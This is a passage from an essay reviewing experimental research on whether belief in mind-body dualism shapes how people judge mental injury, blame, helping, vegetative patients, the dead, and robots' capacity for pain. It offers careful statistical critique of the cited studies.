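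Some reasons to treat the two kinds of injury differently also have nothing to do with souls. Shen rejects substance dualism and thinks emotional pain must be physical, but he does not conclude that the law must treat all pain alike. The cause of a person's emotional pain is often hard to establish, and he doubts whether assault should include inflicting it. He proposes in *Sentencing Enhancement and the Crime Victim's Brain* (2014) that the law treat mental injury as a unique type of physical injury. Courts could then give longer sentences to offenders who cause it, provided they took special care to determine whether the offender's act caused the injury. Persad likewise argues that neuroscience leaves room for moral distinctions between injuries, though he would replace the division between "emotional" and "physical" with finer ones.

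Real verdicts rarely separate physical harm from mental harm. The Jury Expert, a publication about litigation, describes the case of Laura Schubert, a 17-year-old from Texas who sued her church over an exorcism at a youth group meeting. She testified that it left her cut and bruised, and that she later suffered from PTSD and depression and attempted suicide. The jury considered only her claims of assault and false imprisonment and found in her favour, so the verdict doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to each kind of harm. It also doesn't show whether they believed the mind is separate from the body, since many dualists could accept that an assault on her body had injured her mind.

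Researchers could test whether dualism affects such judgements by measuring how strongly people believe in it, then asking them to compare a bodily injury with a mental one that causes as much suffering and lasts as long. If dualists see the body as a shell, they should rate the mental injury as more serious than physicalists do. If dualists think people can simply stop feeling mental pain, they should rate it as less serious than physicalists do.

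### Putting the disorder in the brain

Researchers have also studied how people respond when told that a mental disorder is a problem in the brain. These experiments vary the description of the disorder, not people's belief in dualism. Researchers use dualism to explain the responses, suggesting that people who tacitly separate the mind from the brain may think a fault in the brain is not really the patient's own doing.

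Forstmann and Burgmer, summarizing work by Kvaale and colleagues, report that biological explanations reduce blame but also make people think that patients are more dangerous and less likely to recover. They also cite a 2014 study by Matthew Lebowitz and Woo-kyoung Ahn, which found that such explanations reduced clinicians' empathy for their patients. Forstmann and Burgmer attribute this to "mechanistic dehumanization", or seeing a person as something like a faulty machine.

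The finding about clinicians doesn't fit the simplest version of the legal scholars' argument. If people discount mental suffering because it doesn't seem physical, describing it as physical should make them take it more seriously. Instead, the clinicians apparently felt less for the patient, though they may still have judged his condition to be just as serious. We therefore shouldn't assume that people would care more about mental harm if they became physicalists.

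*Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* (Blakey, Askelund and colleagues, 2017) sets out a plan for two experiments and reviews how neuroscientific explanations affect people's views of offenders. In mock court cases, people held an offender less responsible when they read about his mental illness in neurobiological terms than when they read only about how he thinks. Judges have also been more lenient on balance after hearing neuroscientific evidence, both in mock sentencing and in real cases. Students recommended shorter prison sentences for a fictional offender after taking a course in cognitive neuroscience.

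The students' neuroscience course comes closer than the other studies to changing a general belief about the mind, because it wasn't about one offender's disorder. But it could also weaken belief in free will or make students more sympathetic to people with brain disorders. A shorter sentence also doesn't show that people think the victim suffered less, because they can blame the offender less and still think the crime did terrible harm.

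Blakey and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence that people treat thoughts and brain activity as different kinds of cause. Participants considered a world in which earlier events completely determine what everyone does. When the causes were psychological, 85 per cent of those with an opinion said that people in that world had free will and could be held responsible. When the causes were neurobiological, 38 per cent did.

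A physicalist who takes thoughts to be brain activity should see little difference between these worlds. Blakey and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a neurobiological cause must be somewhat unconscious, and so beyond the control of conscious thought. The researchers call this view dualist, but a physicalist could make the same assumption. She might think that some brain activity is deliberation and some, such as a seizure, bypasses deliberation, and that a description full of neurons and chemicals sounds more like the second kind.

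Brain scans seem to matter less than the explanation that comes with them. In four experiments, *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* tested 1,476 people eligible for jury service. (*Mens rea* is the guilty state of mind that the law requires for many crimes.) Participants read summaries of criminal cases in which an expert testified that a mental disorder excused the defendant. The testimony varied in how much neuroscience it included and whether it came with brain images, but the images had no detectable impact. *The Impact of Neuroimages in the Sentencing Phase of Capital Trials* (Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2014) summarises earlier research as showing that neurological testimony persuaded people more than other kinds of testimony did, and that adding images made no further difference. So people were probably responding to the idea that the brain caused the behaviour, and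 not just to a picture.

### Blame, stigma and control

Dualism could harm people with mental disorders by increasing stigma. Berent writes that intuitive dualism promotes stigma towards psychiatric patients and biases judgements about criminal justice and moral responsibility. She cites earlier research for this claim and did not test it in her own 2023 experiments, which were about copied bodies and the afterlife.

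Her wider theory suggests how this might happen. She thinks people combine dualism with essentialism, the belief that living things have an innate, unchangeable essence in their bodies. People who think of depression as a state of mind, separate from the body, may expect it to pass. When they learn that it is in the brain, they start to see it as part of the body, where they think a person's unchangeable essence is. That would explain why a biological explanation makes people more pessimistic even as it reduces blame.

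If Berent is right, strong dualists should change their view of a patient more than physicalists do when they learn that his disorder is in the brain, because physicalists already assumed it was. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' dualism a week or two before they read about the patient, so that the questions about dualism would be less likely to influence their answers about him.

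Essentialism may also explain most of the effect. Blakey and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people became less pessimistic about treatment after learning that the biological components of an illness can change. This information corrected a belief about whether brains change, and participants could accept it without changing their view of what minds are.

Beliefs about control might account for much of the rest. Someone who thinks that willpower can change a mood but not mend a broken bone would see little reason to compensate the traumatised airline passenger, because they would think the passenger could get over it. They might also blame a depressed colleague for not pulling himself together. If they then heard that the colleague's brain was at fault, they might stop blaming him, but they would also expect him to stay depressed.

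These are roughly the judgements that researchers attribute to dualism, but the man need not be a dualist. We can control our breathing but not our kidneys, and nobody concludes that breathing is immaterial. He may think that moods, like breathing, are physical but controllable. An experiment that measured beliefs about control as well as dualism could show which predicts blame. It would be especially informative to include people who think that minds are physical but that anyone can talk himself out of a low mood.

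### Do dualists help less?

*It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (Genschow, 2023) reports five studies with 1,467 participants in total. The psychologist Oliver Genschow set out to check a 2009 finding that people who believe in free will are more willing to help others. He measured belief in dualism, free will and determinism (the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future), but did not try to change these beliefs.

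Participants rated five statements about dualism from 1 to 7, including "Each person has a non-physical essence that makes that person unique". The measure of helping varied. In the first study, participants said how likely they were to help in ten situations, such as a homeless person asking for money. In the second, they said how many hours they would give to a researcher who needed volunteers for other studies. In the third and fourth, they imagined that a student called Katie Banks lived nearby and was caring for her siblings alone after their parents died in a car crash, and said how many hours they would help her. In the fifth, they reported how often they had done things like pushing a stranger's car or lending something valuable to a neighbour.

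| Study | Participants | Measure of helping | Correlation with dualism | Correlation with free will | Correlation with determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355, Germany | Likelihood of helping in ten situations | 0.26 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 359, Germany | Hours offered to a researcher | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 253, Mechanical Turk | Hours offered to Katie Banks | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
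| 4 | 251, Mechanical Turk | Hours offered to Katie Banks | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 249, Mechanical Turk | Past helping | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Genschow combined the five studies and found an average correlation of 0.26 between belief in dualism and helping (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.43), compared with 0.14 between belief in free will and helping. The correlation with dualism was significant in every study except the fourth.

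The fifth study found a much higher correlation than the others, but none of its belief scales included statements worded in the opposite direction, so participants who tend to agree with everything would score high on all of them. They would probably also claim to have helped often. This would explain why determinism, which nobody expected to make people kind, correlated even more strongly with past helping than dualism did.

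A tendency to agree with everything would also explain the odd result that people who reported more helping appeared to be in a worse mood, with a correlation of −0.40. Genschow reversed the ratings for negative moods and averaged them with the ratings for positive ones, so someone who gives high ratings to every mood scores near the middle of the scale. The average participant scored above the middle, so people who agree with everything would appear to be in a worse mood than average.

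The fourth study contains a further sign of this habit. Participants who believed more strongly that every event is determined in advance also believed more strongly that events are random and unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.60. Probably few people who thought carefully about both sets of statements would agree with both.

Genschow acknowledges the problem but points out that dualism still predicted helping when he took the other beliefs into account. This only partly resolves the problem for the online samples, because the other scales are imperfect measures of the tendency to agree. The German studies provide better evidence, because people who believed in determinism were no more helpful than anyone else, although they had answered questions in the same format. A habit of agreeing therefore probably doesn't explain why dualists were more helpful.

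Leaving out the fifth study and pooling the published figures from the other four in the same way gives a smaller correlation of about 0.16 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26), so dualism would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in helping. In the second study, participants offered the researcher an average of about two and three-quarter hours. Each extra point on the dualism scale went with about 14 more minutes, after controlling for participants' other beliefs and mood.

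The evidence that religiosity doesn't explain the link between dualism and helping is weaker than it looks. Religious people may be more likely both to believe in souls and to help others, so Genschow measured religiosity, but only in the fourth of the five studies. He reports that dualism predicted helping in that study even when he controlled for religiosity. But dualism and helping were practically uncorrelated there, and the link appeared only in an analysis with nine predictors, many of them closely related, and then only barely (*p* = 0.050). Religiosity was also unrelated to helping in that sample, so the analysis had no effect of religiosity to remove.

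The order of the questions may matter too. In the fourth study, participants said how much they would help before they saw any of the statements about souls, whereas in both German studies the statements came first. Reading about each person's unique essence might make someone feel more generous, at least if she agrees with it. Genschow suggests instead that the correlation was weaker in the fourth study because participants first filled in a different questionnaire, about free will and fate. The third study could help settle this because its participants answered the questions in random order, and Genschow has made the data public. If the statements about souls prompted people to help, the link should be stronger among those who read them first.

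### What would make a dualist kinder?

Genschow's results count against the idea that dualists are generally indifferent to other people's troubles. They are less informative about the shell idea, because Katie Banks needs help as a result of bereavement and overwork, and someone who thinks of bodies as mere shells has no reason to care less about those. Testing the shell idea would have required comparing her with someone who needed help because of a bodily injury.

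The results don't contradict the research on health either. Burgmer and Forstmann found a correlation of −0.20 between dualism and healthy habits, so the link with helping is about as weak, and it concerns a different kind of behaviour. The health researchers measured dualism with circles and Genschow used statements about souls, so the two sets of results may not describe the same people. They are therefore not enough to conclude that dualists neglect themselves while looking after others.

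Genschow suggests, as an interpretation for later research to test, that dualists may help others out of self-interest because they expect it to benefit their immortal souls. This explanation requires more than dualism, since the dualist must also think that her soul will survive death and that good deeds will benefit it. Belief in reincarnation or divine judgement could give her such a reason to help. The belief that kind people are happier could also give her a self-interested reason, but a physicalist can share that belief.

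Another possible explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. Thinking that everyone is special may lead people to agree that each person has a non-physical essence that makes them unique, and people who think this way are likely to be helpful. Forstmann and Burgmer also point out that the scale mixes statements about souls with the claim that the mind can't simply be reduced to the brain, which many physicalists accept. Some of the helpful people who scored as dualists may therefore not have believed in souls.

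Mazor's doubts about self-reported helpfulness apply here too. They may explain why the largest correlation came from the study that asked people to describe their own past kindness, but the tendency to agree with everything would also produce this result.

Other research slightly supports the idea that dualists have gentler values. Forstmann and Burgmer cite a 2016 study in which Grankvist and colleagues found that students with stronger dualist beliefs cared less about status and dominance. This is another correlation, and it concerns students' stated values, not how they treat people.

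An experiment could establish whether dualism makes people more helpful, but Genschow writes that psychologists still lack a valid and reliable way to change people's belief in it. He also notes that helping others could instead strengthen belief in dualism. For example, a volunteer who spends time with dying patients may come to feel that they are more than their bodies.

### Reading other minds

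People have to notice harm to someone's mind before they can judge how bad it is, so dualism might be linked to concern for others through the ability to understand their thoughts. Berent found a correlation of 0.24 between dualism and skill at reading minds, which is weak evidence for such a link. But she manipulated neither, and her theory does not imply that dualism makes people better at reading minds.

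Nor does understanding what someone believes amount to caring about him. A con man needs to know exactly what his victim believes.

Still, thinking a lot about other people's minds could make someone both more dualist and more helpful, which would make dualism correlate with helping even if it had no effect on helping. This could probably explain only part of Genschow's correlation of 0.16. Skill at reading minds correlated with dualism at 0.24 in Berent's study, so to explain the whole correlation, it would have to correlate with helping at about 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or roughly 0.7, which is implausibly high for a test about characters in short stories. That estimate is rough because Berent and Genschow measured dualism in different ways, and a better test of mind-reading might correlate more strongly with dualism.

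The research on clinicians suggests that how people think about a particular patient may matter more than their general beliefs. A psychiatrist who reads about a man's neurotransmitters may feel less for him simply because she has stopped thinking about what his life is like, even if her view of the soul hasn't changed. Researchers could test this by asking some participants to describe what an injured man is going through and others to describe what is happening in his nervous system, then asking everyone how badly he has been hurt. If the two groups gave different answers but had the same views about mind and body, the difference would be due to what they had focused on rather than to dualism.

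## Do people think the unconscious and the dead can be harmed?

In 2011, American researchers reported that people attribute less mind to a patient in a vegetative state than to a dead man. The difference mostly disappeared when other researchers asked clearer questions, though people who believe in a soul do attribute more mind to the dead. Judgements of harm may also affect beliefs about minds. After reading about deliberate cruelty to a robot, people are slightly less sure that it can't feel pain.

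A patient in a persistent vegetative state opens and closes her eyes as if waking and sleeping, but gives no sign of perceiving anything. In *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state*, Holland, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2014) drew on interviews with relatives and experts to argue that such patients are neither straightforwardly alive nor simply dead. One man said of his brother, "He's already dead. The only reason he's not dead is because his heart pumps".

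Epicurus argued that death is not bad for us, because we no longer exist once we die. The same argument seems to apply to a patient whose mind is permanently gone. People can reject it if they believe that the mind survives, which requires believing that it can exist separately from the body. But they can also reject it if they believe that losing thirty years of life is bad for someone who never notices the loss, and a physicalist can believe this too. Beliefs about whether the dead have minds therefore only partly explain whether people think the dead can be harmed.

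### Less mind than a dead man

Gray, Knickman and Wegner (2011), in *More dead than dead*, gave 201 people one of three stories in which a truck hits David's car as he travels home from dinner. Depending on the story, David recovers fully, dies, or enters a persistent vegetative state. Participants then rated six statements, such as "David has a personality" and "David knows right from wrong", from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2015), in *More Dead than Dead?*, report average ratings of 1.77 for the healthy David, −0.29 for the dead one and −1.73 for the vegetative one. The vegetative David scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the dead one, which is a large difference.

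On average, participants were close to neutral about whether the dead David had a mind, and they denied that the patient had one much more firmly. Ratings of the dead David varied widely (SD = 1.76), so the near-neutral average probably reflects a mix of people who thought his mind lived on and people who were sure it hadn't.

Gray and colleagues suggested two explanations. People may tacitly believe in an immaterial mind that outlives the body, or they may see others as either minds or bodies, so that a patient in a bed seems to be only a body while a dead man is still imagined as a person. In a second experiment, with 143 people, they added a story that drew attention to David's embalmed and buried corpse. Non-religious participants rated the corpse (−1.51) and the patient (−1.64) about equally, while religious participants rated the corpse at 0.59 and the patient at −1.57. Thinking about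 the body seems to have removed the difference only for people without religious reasons to believe that David lived on after death.

In the third experiment, 55 people imagined that the accident had happened to them. They attributed the least mind to themselves in the vegetative state and judged that state much worse than death.

Dualism alone doesn't predict that people will attribute less mind to the patient than to the dead man. The churchgoer who thinks a fall from a ladder leaves the man himself intact should think the same of David, whether he is dead or vegetative. To rank the patient lower, she must also believe that a soul can do little while attached to a ruined brain, or that his soul has already left and "David" now refers only to the body. Dualism also isn't needed to explain the patient's low rating, because participants had read that his brain was almost completely destroyed,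 and a physicalist would conclude that his mind was gone.

### Which David did people have in mind?

The philosophers Gomes and Parrott (2014), in *Epicurean Aspects of Mental State Attributions*, objected to that description of the brain. The story also said that David's body was only "technically" alive, and put "alive" in quotation marks. Readers' answers could therefore reflect what they thought a man without a brain can do, rather than what they thought about vegetative patients. The description is also misleading, since some vegetative patients seem to respond to speech, and at least a few can apparently answer yes-or-no questions by imagining different activities.

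Gomes and Parrott offered a rival explanation for the dead man's rating too. Someone who thinks the dead no longer exist may hesitate to say that David "doesn't know right from wrong", because the sentence seems to imply that David still exists. Such a person might choose the neutral answer, and the average rating was close to neutral. But if most participants had done this, their ratings would have clustered around zero, and they were spread out.

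Gomes and Parrott then joined Shepherd to test the wording. In their first study, 186 people read one of the original stories or a new one, which said only that David was in a vegetative state after a head injury, was still breathing and would never wake up. The gap between the dead man and the patient reappeared with the original wording, at 1.93 points, but shrank to 0.66 when the story did not mention a destroyed brain. The patient scored lower on memory and on knowing right from wrong, but higher on being able to influence events.

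Gomes and colleagues' second study dealt with an ambiguity about time. Participants who read "David has a personality" may have thought of David as he was before the crash. Similarly, a reader asked whether Anna Karenina loves her son thinks about how Anna behaves in the novel, and doesn't answer no because she is dead by the end. The researchers gave 193 people the same stories, but began each statement with "After his death", "After his accident" or "After his recovery". The dead man's average fell by more than two points, almost exactly to the patient's level in the new story.

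Steppacher and Kissler (2018), in *The living dead?*, repeated all three original experiments in one online survey of 910 people in Germany. They translated the original wording, including its quotation marks and its description of the brain as destroyed. The table below puts all the averages on the scale from −3 to 3.

| Study | Healthy | Dead | Vegetative, brain destroyed | Vegetative, new wording |
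|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, first experiment | 1.77 | −0.29 | −1.73 | not tested |
| Gomes and colleagues, first study | 2.08 | 0.43 | −1.50 | −0.23 |
| Gomes and colleagues, second study | 2.25 | −1.70 | −2.12 | −1.68 |
| Steppacher and Kissler | 1.83 | −0.77 | −0.58 | not tested |

The Germans rated the patient about as highly as the dead man overall, and higher on having emotions and a personality. The wording was nearly identical to the American version, so it can't explain the different results, except perhaps through one phrase. "Vegetative state" became *Wachkoma* ("waking coma"), the common German term, which may sound more hopeful.

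The German result could also depend partly on whom Steppacher and Kissler excluded. They left out 72 people who misreported what had happened to David, including 43 who had read the vegetative story and said he had died. The researchers point out that these 43 may have been expressing an opinion rather than making a mistake. But even if all 43 had given the lowest possible ratings, including them would have lowered the patient's average only to about −0.97, still close to the dead man's. The gap would have been much smaller than the American one of 1.44 points.

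Steppacher and Kissler argue that tacit dualism can't explain the national difference either, because dualists should attribute more mind to the dead, and the Americans did not attribute significantly more than the Germans. But their published figures imply a *p*-value of about 0.06 for that comparison, so it is weak evidence that the two countries agree about the dead. The difference between the countries is much clearer for the patient.

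### What believers in a soul say

Religious belief was still related to people's judgements after the questions were clarified. In the second study by Gomes and colleagues, the most religious third of participants attributed significantly more mind to the dead David than to the David whose brain had been destroyed. Among the least religious third, ratings of the dead man and the two patients did not differ significantly.

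Participants who agreed more strongly that the soul lives on also attributed more mind to the dead David. The correlation was 0.38 in the first study and 0.68 in the second, where belief in the soul statistically explained nearly half the variation. The first correlation may have been lower because vaguer questions led some people to rate David as he was in life, which their beliefs about his soul would not affect. However, each figure comes from fewer than 50 people, who gave their views about souls after reading about a death. The link is also nearly true by definition, because someone who says that David's soul lives on has already said that something of him remains.

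Believers' views of the vegetative patient are more informative about harm. If they thought his soul had left, they should attribute less mind to him than non-believers do. In Germany, they attributed slightly more. The most religious third attributed more mind than the least religious third to the patient, the dead man and the corpse, but not to the healthy David.

Steppacher and Kissler describe a survey of European doctors and paramedical staff, by Demertzi and colleagues, that supports the same conclusion. About 60 per cent said that vegetative patients can feel pain, and religion was the best predictor of that answer. Judging that a patient can feel pain is much closer to judging harm than rating David's personality is. The result also suggests that religious belief can make people more worried about an unresponsive body, contrary to the idea that dualists see the body as just a shell.

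People can have reasons other than belief in souls for giving that answer. In another survey, as many as 70 per cent of German and Canadian physicians said these patients can feel pain, and some may have said so because they know how often colleagues misdiagnose the condition. In the German sample, working participants with a medical background also attributed more mind to the patient than other workers did.

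Believing that the patient can feel pain also does not settle whether to withdraw treatment. Someone who believes in souls might want to continue feeding him because they think his soul is still there, or to stop because they think it will be better off elsewhere. A doctor who fears that the patient is suffering has a reason to relieve his pain, and perhaps to let him die. Researchers would need to ask about souls, pain and treatment separately to find out which belief matters to the decision.

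### A fate worse than death

People may fear the vegetative state because nothing of them would be left, or because enough would be left to suffer. In the American experiment, people who attributed less mind to the vegetative state judged it to be worse. In Germany, by contrast, people who attributed more mind to David, who was in a vegetative state, tended to think it would be worse to end up like him (a correlation of 0.25).

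The Americans also rated the vegetative state 1.52 points worse than death on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.39 points among the Germans. When considering their families, the Americans rated it 1.04 points worse than death, while the Germans saw almost no difference. Steppacher and Kissler had predicted a smaller gap in Germany, reasoning that Americans value personal autonomy more. They also suggest that the Nazi murder of disabled people may have made Germans reluctant to call any life worse than death. The American experiment had only 55 participants, which may be too few to support either explanation.

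*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients*, a review of attitudes to patients who have lost their mental capacities, cites studies from several cultures in which people, including physicians, judged the vegetative state worse than death. It also cites evidence that people consider a chronic minimally conscious state, in which some awareness remains, to be worse still. This gives some support to the idea that fear of suffering influences these judgements, since we would expect the opposite ranking if people thought awareness made the condition less bad. The review warns against taking "worse than death" literally when deciding how to treat a patient who never said what they wanted.

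### When the harm comes first

Mazor suspects that judgements of harm can shape beliefs about minds, instead of the other way round, and some experiments support this. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) reported four experiments in which reading about intentional harm to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse led people to attribute more mind to the victim.

The Association for Psychological Science's press release *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes some of the stories. In one, a nurse deliberately unplugs a vegetative patient's food supply, while the comparison group reads that she does her job satisfactorily. In another, a scientist stabs a social robot called George with a scalpel. Participants who read about harm attributed a capacity for pain to the victims and also gave them more credit for abilities such as feeling hunger,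 exerting self-control and planning ahead.

Ward's explanation is that people understand a wrong as something one party does to another. When they read about an obvious wrong, they feel that there must be a victim, so they credit the patient or the robot with the mental capacities a victim needs.

The fifth experiment showed a limit to the effect. Participants who read that a boss physically abused Sharon, a fully conscious woman, attributed less mind and less capacity for pain to her than those who read that he behaved normally. Ward and his co-authors interpret this as dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to a victim.

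A simpler explanation may be that a man who stabs a robot out of spite acts as though it can be hurt, and readers take this as a hint that it can. The ambiguity about time that misled people about David is a less likely explanation, because it would affect the harmed and unharmed versions equally.

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered replications of the robot experiment, with 429 and 677 people. Participants rated George's capacity for pain slightly higher when the scientist stabbed the robot than when he oiled its circuits. The differences were about 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for the smallest effect in the original paper. Every group still tended to disagree that the robot could feel pain. In the second replication, the average rating for a version of George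 that could detect and express emotions rose from 2.14 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The wider claim, that harm makes people see a mind in general, did not replicate. Wieringa and colleagues split the effect on mind into an indirect part, which works through perceived pain, and a direct part, which is whatever remains:

*total effect = indirect effect + direct effect*

*first replication: −0.05 = 0.13 − 0.18*

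*second replication: −0.01 = 0.20 − 0.21*

They suggest that participants both humanised the robot and dehumanised it, perhaps to justify the cruelty. But if harm raises the pain ratings and leaves the other ratings unchanged, the indirect effect must arithmetically be positive and the direct effect negative, whether or not participants dehumanised the robot. Reading about a stabbing may simply make people think about pain.

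An experiment with pictures gives some support to that simpler account. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, and with either a taser or a flower pointed at it. People attributed more mind to the burned faces, but whether the gesture was hostile or friendly made no difference. Ward's explanation requires a wrongdoer, but here a visible injury was enough. Cruelty may not be necessary either, since *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* reports that helping a robot also increases the mind people see in it. That fits a broader version of the theory, in which people also perceive a mind in the recipient of a kind act.

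These follow-up studies used robots and computer-generated faces, so they don't show how well the results for vegetative patients and corpses would replicate. Most people are confident that a robot feels nothing, but doctors disagree about whether vegetative patients feel anything, so a story may change people's minds more easily about patients than about robots.

If the effect does extend to patients, it would complicate any survey about withdrawing treatment. Someone who opposes withdrawal on religious grounds might see it as a wrong done to the patient and conclude that he must be able to suffer it. She would then report a belief in the soul, a belief that he has a mind and an objection to withdrawal, and her objection would seem to follow from her view of his mind. To test this, researchers could ask one group about the patient's mind before mentioning withdrawal and another group afterwards.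 If opponents of withdrawal attributed more mind to him only when asked afterwards, their objection would be shaping their view of his mind.

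## Do people think a mind could exist in a computer?

People readily say that a machine has beliefs or sees colours, but most deny that it feels pain, even when it behaves just like a creature that does. Yet Americans think it more likely than not that some AI system will have subjective experience by 2100. Researchers disagree about how much of the reluctance to attribute pain to machines comes from what machines are made of, and how much from what people imagine machines can do.

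### Thinking and feeling

A chess program that works out a winning move does something like thinking, but it need not feel anything good or bad. If it feels nothing, switching it off mid-game can't hurt it. Someone who accepts only that computers can think therefore has little reason to worry about harming one, unless they think agency or desires matter even without feeling. But if they accept that a computer could be in pain, they also have to accept that people could be cruel to it.

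Ordinary judgements also seem to distinguish experience from agency. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 1,200 people to compare characters that included a baby, a frog, a robot and God. Reuter explains that, in their answers, mental capacities fell into two groups: experience, such as hunger, fear and pain, and agency, such as planning and memory. The researchers also asked which of two characters participants would find it more painful to harm. These answers correlated at 0.85 with how much experience participants attributed to the characters, but at only 0.26 with how much agency.

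### A brain or a processor

Robots usually differ from people in both material and behaviour, so someone who denies that a robot feels pain might be thinking of what it is made of or how it acts. The philosopher Bryce Huebner separated the two in a pair of experiments published in 2010. He varied whether a character had a human or a robot body, and whether a brain or a computer processor controlled it. Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* describes one of these characters as a robot that acted exactly like a human being.

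In the first experiment, 95 people each considered one of the four combinations. They said whether the character had a simple mathematical belief and whether it felt pain. Huebner's test statistics imply that roughly these percentages agreed:

| Body | Control | It has the belief | It feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Brain | 73 | 82 |
| Human | Processor | 56 or 64 | 44 |
| Robot | Brain | 65 | 39 |
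| Robot | Processor | 64 | 20 or 24 |

Replacing either the character's brain or its body roughly halved the proportion of participants who accepted that it felt pain, but made little difference to whether they accepted that it had beliefs. Still, 11 of the 25 people who read about a character with a human body and a processor instead of a brain said that it felt pain, so many participants did not treat a living brain as essential for pain.

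The second experiment, with 109 people, replaced pain with happiness, using the statement "It feels happy when it gets what it wants". This time, the human body with a processor scored significantly lower than the human body with a brain (*p* = 0.041), but the robot body with a brain did not. People may think that pain needs flesh but happiness needs only a brain. That would fit Reuter's view that many people locate pain in the injured body part, though with only about 25 people in each group, the difference between the two experiments is weak evidence.

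The small groups also weaken Huebner's main contrast, that material matters more for feeling than for belief. To support this, the effect of material on judgements of feeling must differ from its effect on judgements of belief by more than chance would produce. Finding a significant effect for one and none for the other isn't enough, and neither experiment found a significant difference between the two effects (*p* = 0.13 for pain and 0.16 for happiness). The belief question was also noisy, as about a quarter of the people who read about an ordinary human with an ordinary brain did not agree that he had the mathematical belief.

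### The robot that saw red

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery used a much simpler machine, a robot called Jimmy with wheels, a video camera and two grasping arms. In one scenario it picked out a box of the right colour and moved it, and in another it avoided something that would cause a person pain. Lay people tended to say that Jimmy saw red (an average of 5.15 on a scale from 1, "clearly no", to 7, "clearly yes") but not that it felt pain (2.54). People with a background in philosophy mostly denied both, with an average of 3.48 for seeing red.

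Philosophers usually treat seeing red and feeling pain as conscious experiences of the same kind. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) concluded that lay people don't group them this way and instead connect experience with *valence*, whether a state feels pleasant or unpleasant. Their evidence was that people were more willing to say that a robot could smell something neutral than that it could smell vomit or bananas. Sytsma abandoned this explanation after further experiments. Other researchers have found that people tend to group pain with hunger and fear, as capacities of the body, and seeing with remembering and choosing.

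Critics think that the word "see" produced the result. A supermarket door "sees" a customer in the sense that it detects her, and people may have meant only this about Jimmy. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols therefore let participants choose from several descriptions, including that Jimmy "detected green" or "identified the green box". Only 28 per cent then said that Jimmy saw green, compared with 57 per cent for Timmy, a human student who did the same task.

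In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma replied that something must be wrong with a questionnaire if barely half the participants say that a student with normal eyesight saw green. When he repeated the study with 90 people, 42 per cent said that Jimmy saw the colour and 67.5 per cent said that Timmy did. When he changed the wording from "blue" to "the blue box", slightly more than half said that Jimmy saw it. In a separate study, participants gave similar answers when asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red. Reuter notes, however, that people might answer differently about colours in a dream, where there is nothing outside to detect.

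The low rating for pain, which the critics don't contest, matters more for judgements of harm than the dispute over seeing. But the rating doesn't show that people think metal can't feel. When Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological. "Mechanical" could refer to what the robot is made of or to how little it can do. A robot with only a few motors and a camera may seem too simple to feel pain, whatever it is made of.

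### Matching the behaviour

Sytsma and Machery had themselves explained how to avoid this problem. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had found that people would say that a company intends or regrets something, but not that it feels joy or pain. They concluded that people think feelings require the right physical make-up. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery objected that companies also behave differently from people. Their participants rated how natural "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" sounded at 1.6 out of 7, but rated a statement that Acme was eating a burrito with hot sauce even lower, at 1.2. Companies can't wince or eat, so both low ratings could reflect what companies do rather than what they are made of. Researchers who want to show that material matters must therefore compare beings that function and behave alike.

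McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, came closer to meeting this standard. They described a fictional Japanese company that makes silicon robot babies for training teenagers in childcare. The robots cry when pinched and need their nappies changed, and nobody who spent a day with one could tell it from a newborn. In the first of two experiments, 81 people rated whether a human baby, Jane, and her robot double, Jane-R, would each feel pain when stung by a bee, an itch when a fly landed on its nose, warmth in the sun, and pressure on its arm. They also compared robot and living versions of a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap.

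The living versions received much higher ratings, although the robots behaved identically. More people attributed sensations to the flytrap than to the robot baby. McLaughlin and Rose suspect that this is because a plant, unlike a robot, is made of material similar to ours.

Their second experiment, with 170 people, tested whether the denial was just a hasty reaction. It included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. People who solved all three were, on the whole, slightly less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, so reflection doesn't seem to make people more open to the idea.

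The design invited participants to contrast the two babies. They always rated the robot before its living twin, and the story stressed that one had silicon chips and the other had neurons. More importantly, the story matched the babies only in outward behaviour. Functionalists also care about the internal processes that link the sting to the cry, and a company that wants to train teenagers only needs a doll that cries, whether or not it has anything resembling pain. A participant could deny that Jane-R feels pain and still accept that a computer reproducing every process in Jane's brain would feel it.

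McLaughlin and Rose acknowledge that they didn't test this, and they think the required kind of internal match would be hard to explain to people with no background in the subject. They also point out that a dualist could give the same answers as someone who thinks feeling requires living tissue. The dualist might believe that immaterial minds connect to biological brains but not to silicon ones.

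### Can function explain the answers?

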